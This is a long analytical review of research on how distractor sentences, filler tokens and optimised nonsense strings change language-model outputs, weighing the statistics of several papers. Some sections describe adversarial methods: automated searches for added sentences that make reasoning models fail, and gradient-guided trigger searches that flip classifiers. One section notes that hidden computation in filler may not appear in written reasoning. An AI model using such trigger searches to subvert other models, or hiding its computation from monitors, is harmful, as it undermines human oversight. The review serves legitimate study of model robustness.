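The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, depends on Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero can pull far down. The model behind the figure, a small version of DeepSeek R1, fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one test of tool use. The ordinary average of its 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. Lee and colleagues also argue that random text is enough to make models misbehave, and cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on a test of social bias, but that result comes from the hard negatives. The model scored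 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with random chats.

Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as the distractor more closely resembled the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the extra steps probably came from considering the distractor, not from prompt length. The researchers also measured attention in a four-billion-parameter reasoning model as it answered simple arithmetic questions padded with useless statistics. Strong attention to the distractor was far more common when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

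This fits the distraction view but does not establish the direction of causation. Once a model has begun to write about the useless statistics, it will attend to them again, whatever made it start. Lee and colleagues also point out that a model may attend to a distractor in order to dismiss it. To show that attention to the distractor causes the errors, an experimenter would have to reduce that attention and see whether the answers improve.

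Access to retrieval and calculator tools improved the models' results on clean prompts but worsened them on noisy ones. The researchers attribute the drop to wrong partial conclusions reappearing in later planning steps, and to the model continuing to search based on irrelevant text.

### The cat sentence and its companions

An automated search produced the fixed sentences of Rajeev and colleagues, which the press covered as a story about cats. The search used DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model, as a cheaper substitute for the reasoning model R1. One language model proposed additions to a mathematics problem, V3 answered the altered problem, and a judge compared its answer with the correct one. This repeated for up to 20 rounds. The search made V3 fail on 574 of 1,618 problems it had previously solved, or 35%. R1 failed on 114 of the 574 altered problems.

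Roughly 55 of these failures remained after checking by hand. Only about 60% of the altered problems counted as failures for R1 still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. The 35% is also hard to interpret, because a 2% chance of accidental error per attempt would by itself produce at least one failure in 20 attempts on 33% of problems.

The later test of the three fixed sentences is fairer because it also measured how often the models failed without them. The sentences raised the failure rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, an increase of 200%, or about seven more problems in 225. The abstract overstates the increase as more than 300%, and The Decoder repeated that figure in a subheading of *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*.

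The headline figure combines results for three different kinds of sentence. One asks whether the answer could be around 175, and it raised R1's error rate more than the other two did, doubling it. This sentence doesn't change the correct answer, but it looks relevant, because people who suggest a number usually have some reason for it. In one geometry problem with the answer 61, R1 reached a contradiction and then settled on 175, giving the problem's suggestion as its reason. In the paper's example of the same sentence, V3's answer changes from 171.43 to 160. The correct answer is 160, so the two numbers are probably in the wrong order.

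The advice to save a fifth of one's earnings can also become relevant, depending on the problem. In one example, Kim spends $25,000 to open a shop, has monthly expenses of $1,500 and recovers the opening cost in ten months, so her monthly revenue must be $4,000. With the advice added, V3 answered $4,625, which is exactly the revenue she would need if she saved a fifth of each month's profit and recovered the opening cost from the rest, since (4,625 − 1,500) × 0.8 = 2,500. V3 seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem.

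That reading is impossible in most mathematics problems, because they don't involve earnings. When Rajeev and colleagues added the same advice to a question about a logarithmic function, R1's response grew from 5,602 tokens to 11,291 and left out the condition that the logarithm's argument must be positive. However, this is a single pair of responses, which may differ by chance.

The remark about sleeping cats is the only added text that cannot be read as relevant to the answer, and it left R1's error rate unchanged. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models follow hints and apparent conditions than that any irrelevant sentence causes errors.

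Rajeev and colleagues also found that, with the added sentences, 28.0% of responses from R1 and 26.4% from OpenAI's o1 were more than 1.5 times as long as the originals. But reasoning length varies between runs of the same prompt, and the paper gives no comparable figure for repeated runs of the unaltered problems.

### Is it sensible to assume that everything matters?

The savings advice suggests a general objection. People who ask a question usually leave out what does not matter. Shi and colleagues note that most test problems, like exam questions, contain only information that the solution needs. For a model trained on such problems, it is reasonable to treat every number as useful. When an experimenter breaks this convention without warning, the resulting error may come from an assumption that is usually right. The ideal learner described by Nguyen, Jiang and Kong also makes errors for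 this reason when it relies on a task description that turns out to be about something else.

Much of the evidence fits this objection. Sentences on the problem's topic do more harm than sentences on another topic, and sentences with numbers do more harm than general facts. One of o3's responses in the study by Sun and colleagues also looks more like excessive helpfulness than confusion. The question was how many ruined castles in Scotland were unmanned, and two sentences about a payment plan and some paintball guns followed it. The model correctly found 44 castles, then also worked out the total payment and counted the guns. A pupil given the same text might well do the same.

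In a further test, Sun and colleagues removed the final question from each problem, and the models still gave the expected answer in 20–37% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had memorised the problems. But the models may have guessed the obvious question, as a person might after reading what a house cost, what its repairs cost and how much its value rose.

A careful solver has to pay attention to some distractors. In an example from Yang and colleagues, five friends split a restaurant bill that comes to $25, and the added condition is a service fee on bills above $26. The fee doesn't apply, but a solver can know this only after working out the bill and comparing it with the limit.

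Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, apply a similar idea to the worked examples in a prompt. They altered examples while keeping them correct, for instance by adding the weight of the marbles to a problem that asks how many marbles there are. Such examples could lower accuracy on new questions, especially for smaller models, harder tasks and larger shares of altered examples. Their explanation is that a model infers from the examples what kind of question to expect. If a fraction ρ of the examples are altered, the evidence in the prompt is a mixture,

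(1 − ρ) · *P*₀ + ρ · *P*₁

where *P*₀ is the range of ordinary examples and *P*₁ the range of altered ones. As ρ grows, the model's expectations move away from the ordinary questions it will have to answer. Shi and colleagues obtained the complementary result. A worked example that contained a distractor raised accuracy on problems with distractors from 72.4% to 76.8%, at a cost of only one point on ordinary GSM8K problems. Examples thus help when they match the questions that follow, as one would expect if models use them to judge what will matter.

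The most direct test of the objection is to tell the model that some of the text may be irrelevant. Shi and colleagues added a sentence telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information, and Codex's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%. The added text also told the model to solve school mathematics problems, but that instruction alone made no significant difference. If the assumption of relevance had caused the whole loss, the warning should have removed most of it, but it recovered only 5.4 of the 22.6 points. The test is imperfect, because the warning did not identify the useless sentence and an old model may not have followed the warning well. Lee and colleagues tried a prompting method meant to help models find information in long contexts. It changed the average scores of two Qwen models by between −6.2% and +2.0%.

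Repeated sampling also counts against the objection. If a distractor gave a model a fixed but wrong reading of the problem, most of its solutions should contain the same mistake. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each altered problem, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the problems, and a majority vote raised accuracy to 88.1%. So for most problems, the model could ignore the distractor but did so only some of the time.

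General facts are also difficult to mistake for conditions of a problem. Yet gemma-2-2b lost 24 points when Sun and colleagues added enough of them, which looks like a plain failure to select the relevant text. With the same facts, o3 lost less than one point, but it lost more than three with sentences that contained numbers. The objection is therefore more plausible for o3, the stronger model, because its remaining errors came mostly from text that could have belonged to a problem.

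### People and newer models

Comparing models with people would help to decide how much of this counts as failure. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies which found that irrelevant information can significantly lower the accuracy of some children and even adults, so people do not resist it perfectly. Rajeev and colleagues write that people ignore the sentences added in their study, but they did not test this with human participants.

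*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, compares models with pupils only indirectly, because it has no pupil data of its own. The five models it tested did exceptionally well on routine problems. But when a problem made no sense, they often failed to notice and calculated with whatever numbers it contained, as pupils also do. A fair comparison would give people and models the same altered problems, with the same warning, if any.

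The strongest models in these experiments, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 and have since been overtaken, but the losses may not disappear as models improve. The strongest models lost least in Sun and colleagues' arithmetic tests. In Lee and colleagues' tests with noisy prompts, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on clean prompts and still lost more to hard negatives (38.3%) than the open model gpt-oss-120b (30.3%). *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on school problems with one to four distractors and concluded from example responses that neither model was robust. Zhang and colleagues' results on gpt-5.5, a 2026 model, cover changes on individual questions, so they do not give the average loss from a misleading sentence.

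## The view that empty tokens give a model room to compute

Distractors lower a model's accuracy by giving it the wrong material to work with, but filler tokens with no useful content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, sometimes raise it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler between a small system of equations and its answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The usual explanation is that a model performs a full set of calculations at every position in the text, whatever the token, so more positions allow more calculation. If this is right, filler should help only when it comes after the question.

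### How a dot can do work

The calculation can be pictured as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, of which DeepSeek V3 has about sixty. In every row, attention lets a column use information from the columns to its left but not from those to its right. According to an explanation on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the columns for filler tokens can therefore use information from the question to compute, and the column that produces the answer can then use their results.

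Suppose a model must immediately give the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. It can retrieve 74 in the column for "tungsten", before it reaches "carbon". But only the columns after the question have access to all of it, and without filler there are very few of them. The model has to add 74 and 6 and get 80 in those few columns. Ten dots provide ten more columns with access to the whole question, where the model can do part of the work and store the results for the answer column.

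The extra columns make the grid wider but not taller. If one column reaches a result in row 30, other columns can use it only from row 31 upwards, so the number of layers still limits how many steps can follow one from another. Written reasoning avoids this limit because each result becomes a token that enters the next calculation at the bottom row. Filler should therefore help less than written reasoning, and mostly with work the model can do in parallel.

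*Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that extra tokens let a transformer solve a wider range of problems. This work describes what a suitably trained transformer could do, but does not establish whether ordinary training produces one.

### From no benefit to a clear one

Early experiments found no benefit from empty tokens. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took a chat model with 175 billion parameters and replaced its written reasoning with repeated ellipses, ranging from none up to the length of the longest reasoning they had collected for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and on some it fell slightly, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. However, the ellipses had little room to help on most of these tests, since written reasoning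 itself added more than five points on only one, a set of algebra problems, where accuracy rose from 28% to 43%.

Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, likewise found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. A commenter on that post argued that filler should always be neutral or harmful, because a fixed string that is meaningless for every task carries no information about any of them. This is the Bayesian argument again. Its premise is correct, but the conclusion follows only if the model's computation is unlimited. The question about tungsten and carbon already contains all the information the model needs, but the model may not be able to finish the sum before it has to answer. Similarly, a minute of silence can help a person get a sum right without giving them any information about it.

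In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) pointed out that these null results could not show whether transformers are unable to use filler or had not learned to. Small transformers did learn to use it, but they needed training examples that split the particular task into parallel parts. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2024) tried a special pause token. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, models trained with the token throughout pretraining improved on a range of tests, while models given it only in later training had mixed results.

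In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, Greenblatt (2025) found a benefit in commercial models without any such training. The models saw ten solved examples and then had to answer a mathematics problem immediately. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, filler consisting of the numbers 1 to 300 raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, from 45.2% to 51.0%. On generated arithmetic expressions, the numbers 1 to 100 raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%. Dots and mock Latin worked about as well as numbers on the competition problems.

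The prompt also included a statement that filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, which might have improved the answers by itself. Greenblatt tested this after a reader raised it, and found that the filler tokens produced nearly all of the gain. Accuracy was 45.8% with the statement alone, almost the same as with neither, and 50.4% with filler alone.

Only eight of 17 models improved significantly at the 5% level on the competition problems. Five of these would pass a strict correction for making 17 comparisons: three Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gained nothing. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 46.1% to 53.3% on the competition problems but fell from 53.2% to 31.8% on the arithmetic, and Greenblatt does not explain the drop.

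Repeating the question helped Opus 4.5 about as much as filler did, and it helped some weaker models more. Unlike empty filler, a repeated question lets the model attend to the whole first copy while processing the second. Giving Gemini 3 Pro ten copies of each arithmetic problem raised its accuracy to 68.3%. Counting to 1,000 instead of 100 as filler lowered Opus 4.5's arithmetic score from 58.7% to 55.5%, which suggests that too much added length can hurt performance.

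### What the model does at the filler positions

Greenblatt could not look inside the commercial models. Brauer and colleagues therefore studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks with intermediate results that a researcher can name. The first asks for a fact plus a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The second asks for the sum of two atomic numbers. The third asks for a letter of a name that the model has to look up, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana. The fourth gives equations such as *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21 and asks for 3*da* − 79, so the model has to compute 102, 81 and 243 before it reaches 164.

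Each prompt included five solved examples with filler. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1 | 61.0 |
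| System of equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

The figures with filler seem to be the best among several lengths, so they would slightly overstate the benefit. But each test had between 637 and 1,500 questions, so chance cannot explain the larger gains. On the equations, every length of filler gave a significant improvement. On the sum of two facts, DeepSeek V3 corrected 135 of its 1,500 answers, or 9%, with counting as filler. The overall gain was small, so the filler must also have made many right answers wrong.

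On the one-fact task, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled numbers or letters levelled off about ten points lower. The choice of tokens therefore matters little as long as the sequence is regular, perhaps because irregular sequences interfere with the model's other computation. Filler placed before the question did not help on these tasks.

The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations. When the model wrote the filler itself, 25 numbers before each answer, it solved 45.8% of the equations, compared with 28.7% without filler, although it followed the instruction to write only filler in 71% of attempts. A Qwen model much larger than the one in Greenblatt's tests gained four points on letters and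 nothing on addition, so size alone does not produce the effect.

Brauer and colleagues then measured how the answer column's attention is distributed. Between 70% and 90% of it always goes to the instructions and the solved examples. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, the share going to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, this share falls to 3–4% in the same layer, while the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The filler columns place 5–12% of their attention on the question in the middle layers, and later filler columns also attend to earlier ones. The answer column thus gets much of its information indirectly, from the question through the filler.

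Attention shares show where information moves, but not what it is. To identify it, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to activations from an earlier layer to show which token they would produce. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number appeared most strongly in the first few filler columns and the second in later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but their sum did not, which means the model had found the numbers but failed to add them.

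The hidden facts can be read from the filler without knowing them in advance. In questions the model answered correctly, the hidden fact was among the two strongest numbers in the filler in 84.8% of one-fact problems. Both atomic numbers were the top two in only 35.2% of two-fact problems, but a second language model, given a list of the 50 strongest tokens, identified both in 82.3%, partly from related words such as element names. It almost never succeeded when given the list from a different question, so it was not just guessing from the type of task. A model's written reasoning therefore may not show all the computation behind its answer.

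When the model solves the equations without filler, intermediate results such as 102 and 81 appear in successively deeper layers of a single column. With filler, they appear in the same order of depth but are spread across the columns. When the model writes out its reasoning, each result appears just before the position where the model writes it. Filler therefore seems to spread the ordinary single calculation across more columns, without adding a hidden version of written reasoning. This agrees with the limit set by the number of layers, but the evidence is a visual comparison on one task.

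### The transplant test

To test whether the model uses these numbers, Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching. For each column, the model stores keys and values, the numbers that later columns read through attention. The researchers took two questions that add the same number to different facts, such as silicon's atomic number plus 62 and oxygen's atomic number plus 62. They ran the first question but replaced the keys and values stored at the filler positions with those from the second. The correct answer is 76 for the first question and 70 for the second, so if the model uses the filler's content, the replacement should push its answer towards 70.

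Over 500 pairs with a hundred dots, the donor question's answer rose on average from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place and became the model's answer in 6.4% of cases. The transplant changed the answer in some way in 34.7% of cases. The model can still read its own question directly, so one would not expect it to give the donor's answer every time.

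A finer version of the experiment shows that some filler positions matter much more than others. With 50 dots and two atomic numbers to add, the first number was readable in 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 moved the donor's answer up by 65 places, almost as far as the 70 places from transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 moved it by 12 places and never produced the donor's answer. The second number gave a similar result. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 uses what it computes at the filler positions, but it does not establish that this use accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. Testing that would require blocking attention from the filler positions to the question and checking whether the gain disappears.

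### Different models, different filler

Baherwani and colleagues ran such a test as part of a broader study of 17 kinds of filler and 13 models. They gave the models 1,000 multi-step arithmetic problems and 1,000 four-digit multiplication problems, with ten solved examples. They used counting from 1 to 100 as the filler when comparing models. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the models.

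| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
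| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

None of the seven open models in the study gained clearly on arithmetic, but four gained between three and seven points on multiplication. Low starting scores cannot fully explain the lack of clear gains on arithmetic, since Sonnet 4.5 started lower than DeepSeek V3.2 and gained 8.7 points.

The study's largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is not reliable. The model wrote out its reasoning, despite instructions not to, in about 90% of its outputs with filler. The researchers discarded those outputs, which probably left mainly the easier problems. They could prevent this in Opus 4.5 by starting its reply with "Answer:", so the ten-point gains for that model are much better evidence.

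Almost every kind of filler helped Opus 4.5 to some extent. For Qwen3-235B, the kind of filler mattered more, and its effect depended on the number of solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered the model's multiplication accuracy. With ten examples, the same sequences raised it, and the kinds that had worked best without examples did worst. However, this reversed ranking rests on small differences in the ten-example case. With a hundred filler tokens, the effects of the 17 kinds had a standard deviation of 5.2 points without examples but only 1.2 points with ten.

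The simplest form of the computation view, in which any extra column is as good as any other, does not easily explain this sensitivity. A weaker form can, because a column's starting activations come from its token, and some starting activations may be easier for a model to use. The model may also learn from the solved examples how to use the filler. Training Qwen3-235B on filler gave it no lasting benefit, whether by reinforcement learning or by training on examples.

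Some filler had a different effect on a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, which solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems when given ten examples. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, but lists of animals, fruits or NATO alphabet code words lowered it to zero because the model produced long outputs instead of a bare number, as in the examples. When animal names made up a quarter or more of a mixed sequence, the outputs became so long that the server timed out. The animal names thus acted as steering tokens that changed the kind of text the model produced.

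To find the source of the benefit, Baherwani and colleagues compared animal names, which helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code, with Fibonacci numbers, which helped much less. They copied activations from the animal positions into a run with Fibonacci numbers. This restored over 90% of the difference in accuracy at every tested layer up to layer 30, and none at layer 70 or above. The researchers conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. But copying activations at the very start is almost the same as replacing the words, so high recovery there is unsurprising. The later decline is more informative, since it suggests that the useful information has moved from the filler to the answer position before layer 70.

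The blocking test used multiplication problems without solved examples. Counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers stopped the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model cannot have worked on the problem in the filler columns here, because those columns had no access to it. In a separate test with ten examples and random numbers as filler, blocking only the question also did not remove the gain.

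These gains are only a few points, and they come from a model that benefits little from filler in most settings. They do not refute the transplant results for DeepSeek V3, but they show that filler can sometimes help in another way. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that it helps by changing positions or the distribution of attention.

### Filler before the question

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe how such a change in attention could work in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*. They put a row of slashes or similar marks between the system prompt and the question. Because the marks come before the question, the computation at their positions cannot use information from it. Six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters still did slightly better on two sets of competition problems when the marks were added.

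In their explanation, the attention that the added tokens take shrinks the weights on the original tokens by a common factor. Repeated tokens also carry nearly identical information, so they add nearly the same thing to every average. The attention output for a token of the original prompt becomes

new output = λ · old output + Σ_σ

where λ is the fraction of the weight left for the original tokens and Σ_σ is the added tokens' contribution. If a row of slashes takes 10% of the attention, for instance, the old output shrinks to 90% of its size and a tenth of the slashes' common value is added to it.

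This output feeds into the next part of the layer, which processes each column separately. According to Shi, Wan and colleagues, the rescaling and shift leave fewer activations near zero in that part of the first layer. They found that near-zero activations were especially common for digits, operators and conjunctions, which matter most in mathematical reasoning. They suggest that making these activations larger helps the model use the tokens. A random sentence does harm because its words carry varied information, which pushes the output in many directions. Repeating the word "he" 55 times helped, as the explanation predicts.

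The equation is plausible, and it also fits Qwen3-235B's blocked filler, which could contribute only something unrelated to the question. The link from the equation to better reasoning is much weaker. To test this link, the researchers left out the slashes and directly moved near-zero activations in the first layer further from zero. Most scores on reasoning tests rose, but accuracy improved only with certain combinations of the method's adjustable settings. Larger activations might also change a model's answers without improving them on average.

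The gains from the slashes are small given how few problems the tests contain. On MATH-500, they ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 points, or about 2 to 13 of the 500 problems. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the largest gain was 5.2 points, or about one and a half problems per run. The scores are averages over five runs, which reduces the noise from sampling the model's answers but not the dependence on a particular set of questions.

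The researchers also selected favourable settings after seeing the results. In one comparison they tried various lengths of slashes and of question marks and reported the best of each. Even the best row of question marks lowered one model's MATH-500 score from 72.4% to 69.6%. Without any added tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scores 41.8%, 43.0% or 35.4% on MATH-500 in different parts of the paper. This spread of 7.6 points is far larger than the model's reported gain of 0.3 points in the main comparison. Choosing the best settings after seeing the results tends to produce improvements like those reported for all six models, even if the slashes do nothing.

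The accounts seem to conflict most directly over the filler's position, which also affects refusals. Shi, Wan and colleagues tested slashes as filler in four positions, using one model that scored 72.4% on MATH-500 without filler. Slashes between the instructions and the question raised the score to 75.0%. Slashes at the beginning lowered it to 69.6%, at a random point to 51.2%, and at the end of the input to zero. But Brauer and colleagues found that filler at the end of the question gave large gains.

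The result was zero because the model continued the row of slashes at the end of the input and never began to answer, so it doesn't show whether the extra columns could have helped. Qwen3.5-397B failed in a similar way with animal names. In the experiments with large gains, solved examples showed the model how to go from filler to answer, and the word "Answer:" marked where the filler ended. Without such a signal, a row of slashes makes another slash the likely next token.

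The remaining disagreement is about filler placed before the question. Besides the null result for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, Baherwani and colleagues also tested Opus 4.5 with the word "pause" repeated. Placing this filler after the question raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points and arithmetic accuracy by 6.7. Placing it before the question changed them by +1.6 and −1.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. These models had to answer immediately, while the smaller models in the experiments with slashes wrote out their solutions, so a small shift at the start could affect many more tokens. The activation-shift account could therefore be right about a small effect in the smaller models' setting, but it cannot explain gains of 10 to 30 points that appear only when the filler follows the question. To test whether the small effect is real, researchers would have to fix the kind and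 length of filler in advance and use many more problems.

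## The view that strings meaningless to people can mean something to a model

In the accounts of filler, a row of dots is empty and affects the model through extra computation or a shift in attention. On another account, some strings only look empty to people. A model learns in training which tokens tend to go together, including associations that no person would notice, so an unreadable string that steers the model would be relevant to it. This view is compatible with the Bayesian argument, which implies only that uninformative text should have no effect.

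The claim is interesting only if "meaning" is more than having an effect. A knock can make an old radio change stations, but the knock doesn't mean anything to the radio. Words work more regularly, since related words have related effects and someone who replaces one with another can roughly predict how the result will change. Researchers can check whether the tokens of an unreadable string work the same way.

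### Searching for a string

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* described an early version of the search that produces such strings. The researchers choose an output and place a few arbitrary tokens next to the input. They then calculate how a small change in each token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input) would change the probability of the chosen output. From this they quickly estimate which other tokens would raise that probability, try the promising ones, keep the best and repeat. The procedure does not favour readable text, so the results often look random.

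Three added words found in this way lowered a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another experiment used models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. The researchers connected such triggers with known biases in the training data, so "nobody" carried information for the model, though not the kind its designers intended. Triggers also worked on models the search had not used. This would be surprising if they exploited an accident in a single network, but models trained on the same data can share its biases.

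### Taking optimised prompts apart

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined optimised prompts with harmless effects. They had Pythia-6.9B, an open model without chat training, continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token prompts that made it produce exactly the same continuations. They found 208 such prompts. One passage, about an autoimmune reaction, continued with "attack the body's own tissues". The matching prompt is mostly meaningless fragments, but it contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends with "they".

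The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time, accepting a deletion only if the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, so roughly a fifth of all the tokens were unnecessary. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar material made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the remaining ones. The surplus probably arises because the search has to fill ten positions even when fewer would be enough.

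The last token could almost never be removed. It usually leads into the continuation as it would in ordinary text, for example "they" before "attack". Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the optimised prompts never occur side by side in Pythia's training data, but the last token and the first token of the continuation do so about as often as neighbouring tokens in natural text.

Next, the researchers replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the training data. On average, 303 replacements per token left the continuation unchanged, but half of the tokens had 15 or fewer such replacements. Tokens with few such replacements acted as keywords, and their replacements were often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Other tokens had many replacements with nothing in common, although deleting the token changed the continuation.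 Rakotonirina and colleagues call these fillers, but they are interchangeable only in a relative sense, since an average of 97% of replacements across all tokens changed the continuation.

Some replacements sensibly changed a single word of the continuation. Replacing "feather" with "bands" turned "as if they were a single bird" into "as if they were a single band", and replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" turned the largest city in Arizona into the largest city in Canada. Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word. In these cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token. Token order also mattered, since shuffling all the tokens reduced the similarity between the old and new continuations to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06.

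These results support both the view that irrelevant tokens are inert and the view that they can mean something to a model. The removable tokens had practically no effect, even inside a string that steered the model. The keywords and the last token worked through associations that the model had learned from ordinary text. The tokens that could be replaced but not removed fit neither view well. Their presence mattered more than their content, which is closer to the explanations of filler that rely on position or attention.

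Ordinary prompts also mix necessary and unnecessary tokens. The researchers could delete 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. The proportion of unnecessary tokens may be much smaller for chat assistants, however. For OLMo-7B, another open model, deletion shortened 60% of the optimised prompts and removed an average of 1.2 tokens per prompt. For its chat-trained version, deletion shortened only 27% of the prompts and removed an average of 0.4 tokens. The test also does not detect deletions that shift the model's probabilities without changing its preferred continuation.

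Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, measured such shifts by deleting each token and calculating how much the probabilities of typical continuations changed. In one optimised prompt for a small model trained on children's stories, deleting the final full stop had an effect of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for the next most influential token. The readable sentence that this prompt imitated also depended most on its full stop, with an effect of 14.8.

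### Messages in noise

Researchers can also start from a known message, add noise to it and test whether models recover it. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, shuffled the words of a text and inserted special characters. They then searched for a noisy version that two small models would translate back into the original. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of five other models on questions about the text.

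| Version of the text | Questions about invented facts | Simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled, with special characters | 54 | 27 |
| Noisy version found by search | 80 | 54 |

The search therefore added something that models not used in it could also use. But the noisy versions still contained many of the original words, and the method worked much worse when the researchers excluded those words. The experiment is good evidence that models can recover a message from heavy noise, but weaker evidence that they share a private language.

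The prompts in *Talking Nonsense* (2024) are harder to explain by leftover words, because each was 20 tokens long and shared only about two tokens with the text it made a model produce. Prompts for Wikipedia passages often contained fragments of the word "Wikipedia", although the passages never did, so the search had apparently found a label for the type of text.

A string can produce the same output as a sentence without meaning the same thing to the model. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found that machine-made and human prompts with similar outputs produced different patterns of attention and activation. Their preliminary evidence suggests that only natural language activates the parts of the network that specialise in language.

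### Tokens with a learned function

Another approach is to create a new token and train it to have a particular function. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) made tokens for instructions such as answering in French or in 50 to 70 words. They left the model unchanged and adjusted only the new token's vector until the model responded to the token as it did to the written instruction. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, the tokens worked about as well as the written instructions: 92.0% of responses met the requirement with the tokens, compared with 91.7% with the instructions. Users cannot type these tokens because their vectors do not correspond to any text.

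The vector for French ended up closest to the vector for the word "French", and the vectors for length were closest to numbers such as 50 and 70. Each vector started as the average of the vectors for the words in its instruction, so some of this closeness may be left over from the start and not evidence of a readable meaning.

Another token, trained to combine two others, provides a clearer test. Its vector started at zero, training kept it distinct from the instruction tokens, and its final vector was not close to any word's. On instruction pairs absent from its training, 76.9% of responses met both requirements, compared with 66.4% when the word "and" replaced it. A token can therefore have a regular, reusable function without resembling any word, so finding its nearest words cannot determine whether it is meaningful.

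In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a token that made Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, answer in a single sentence, and then asked the model for synonyms of it. One of the synonyms was "lack", which few people would guess is a request for brevity. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

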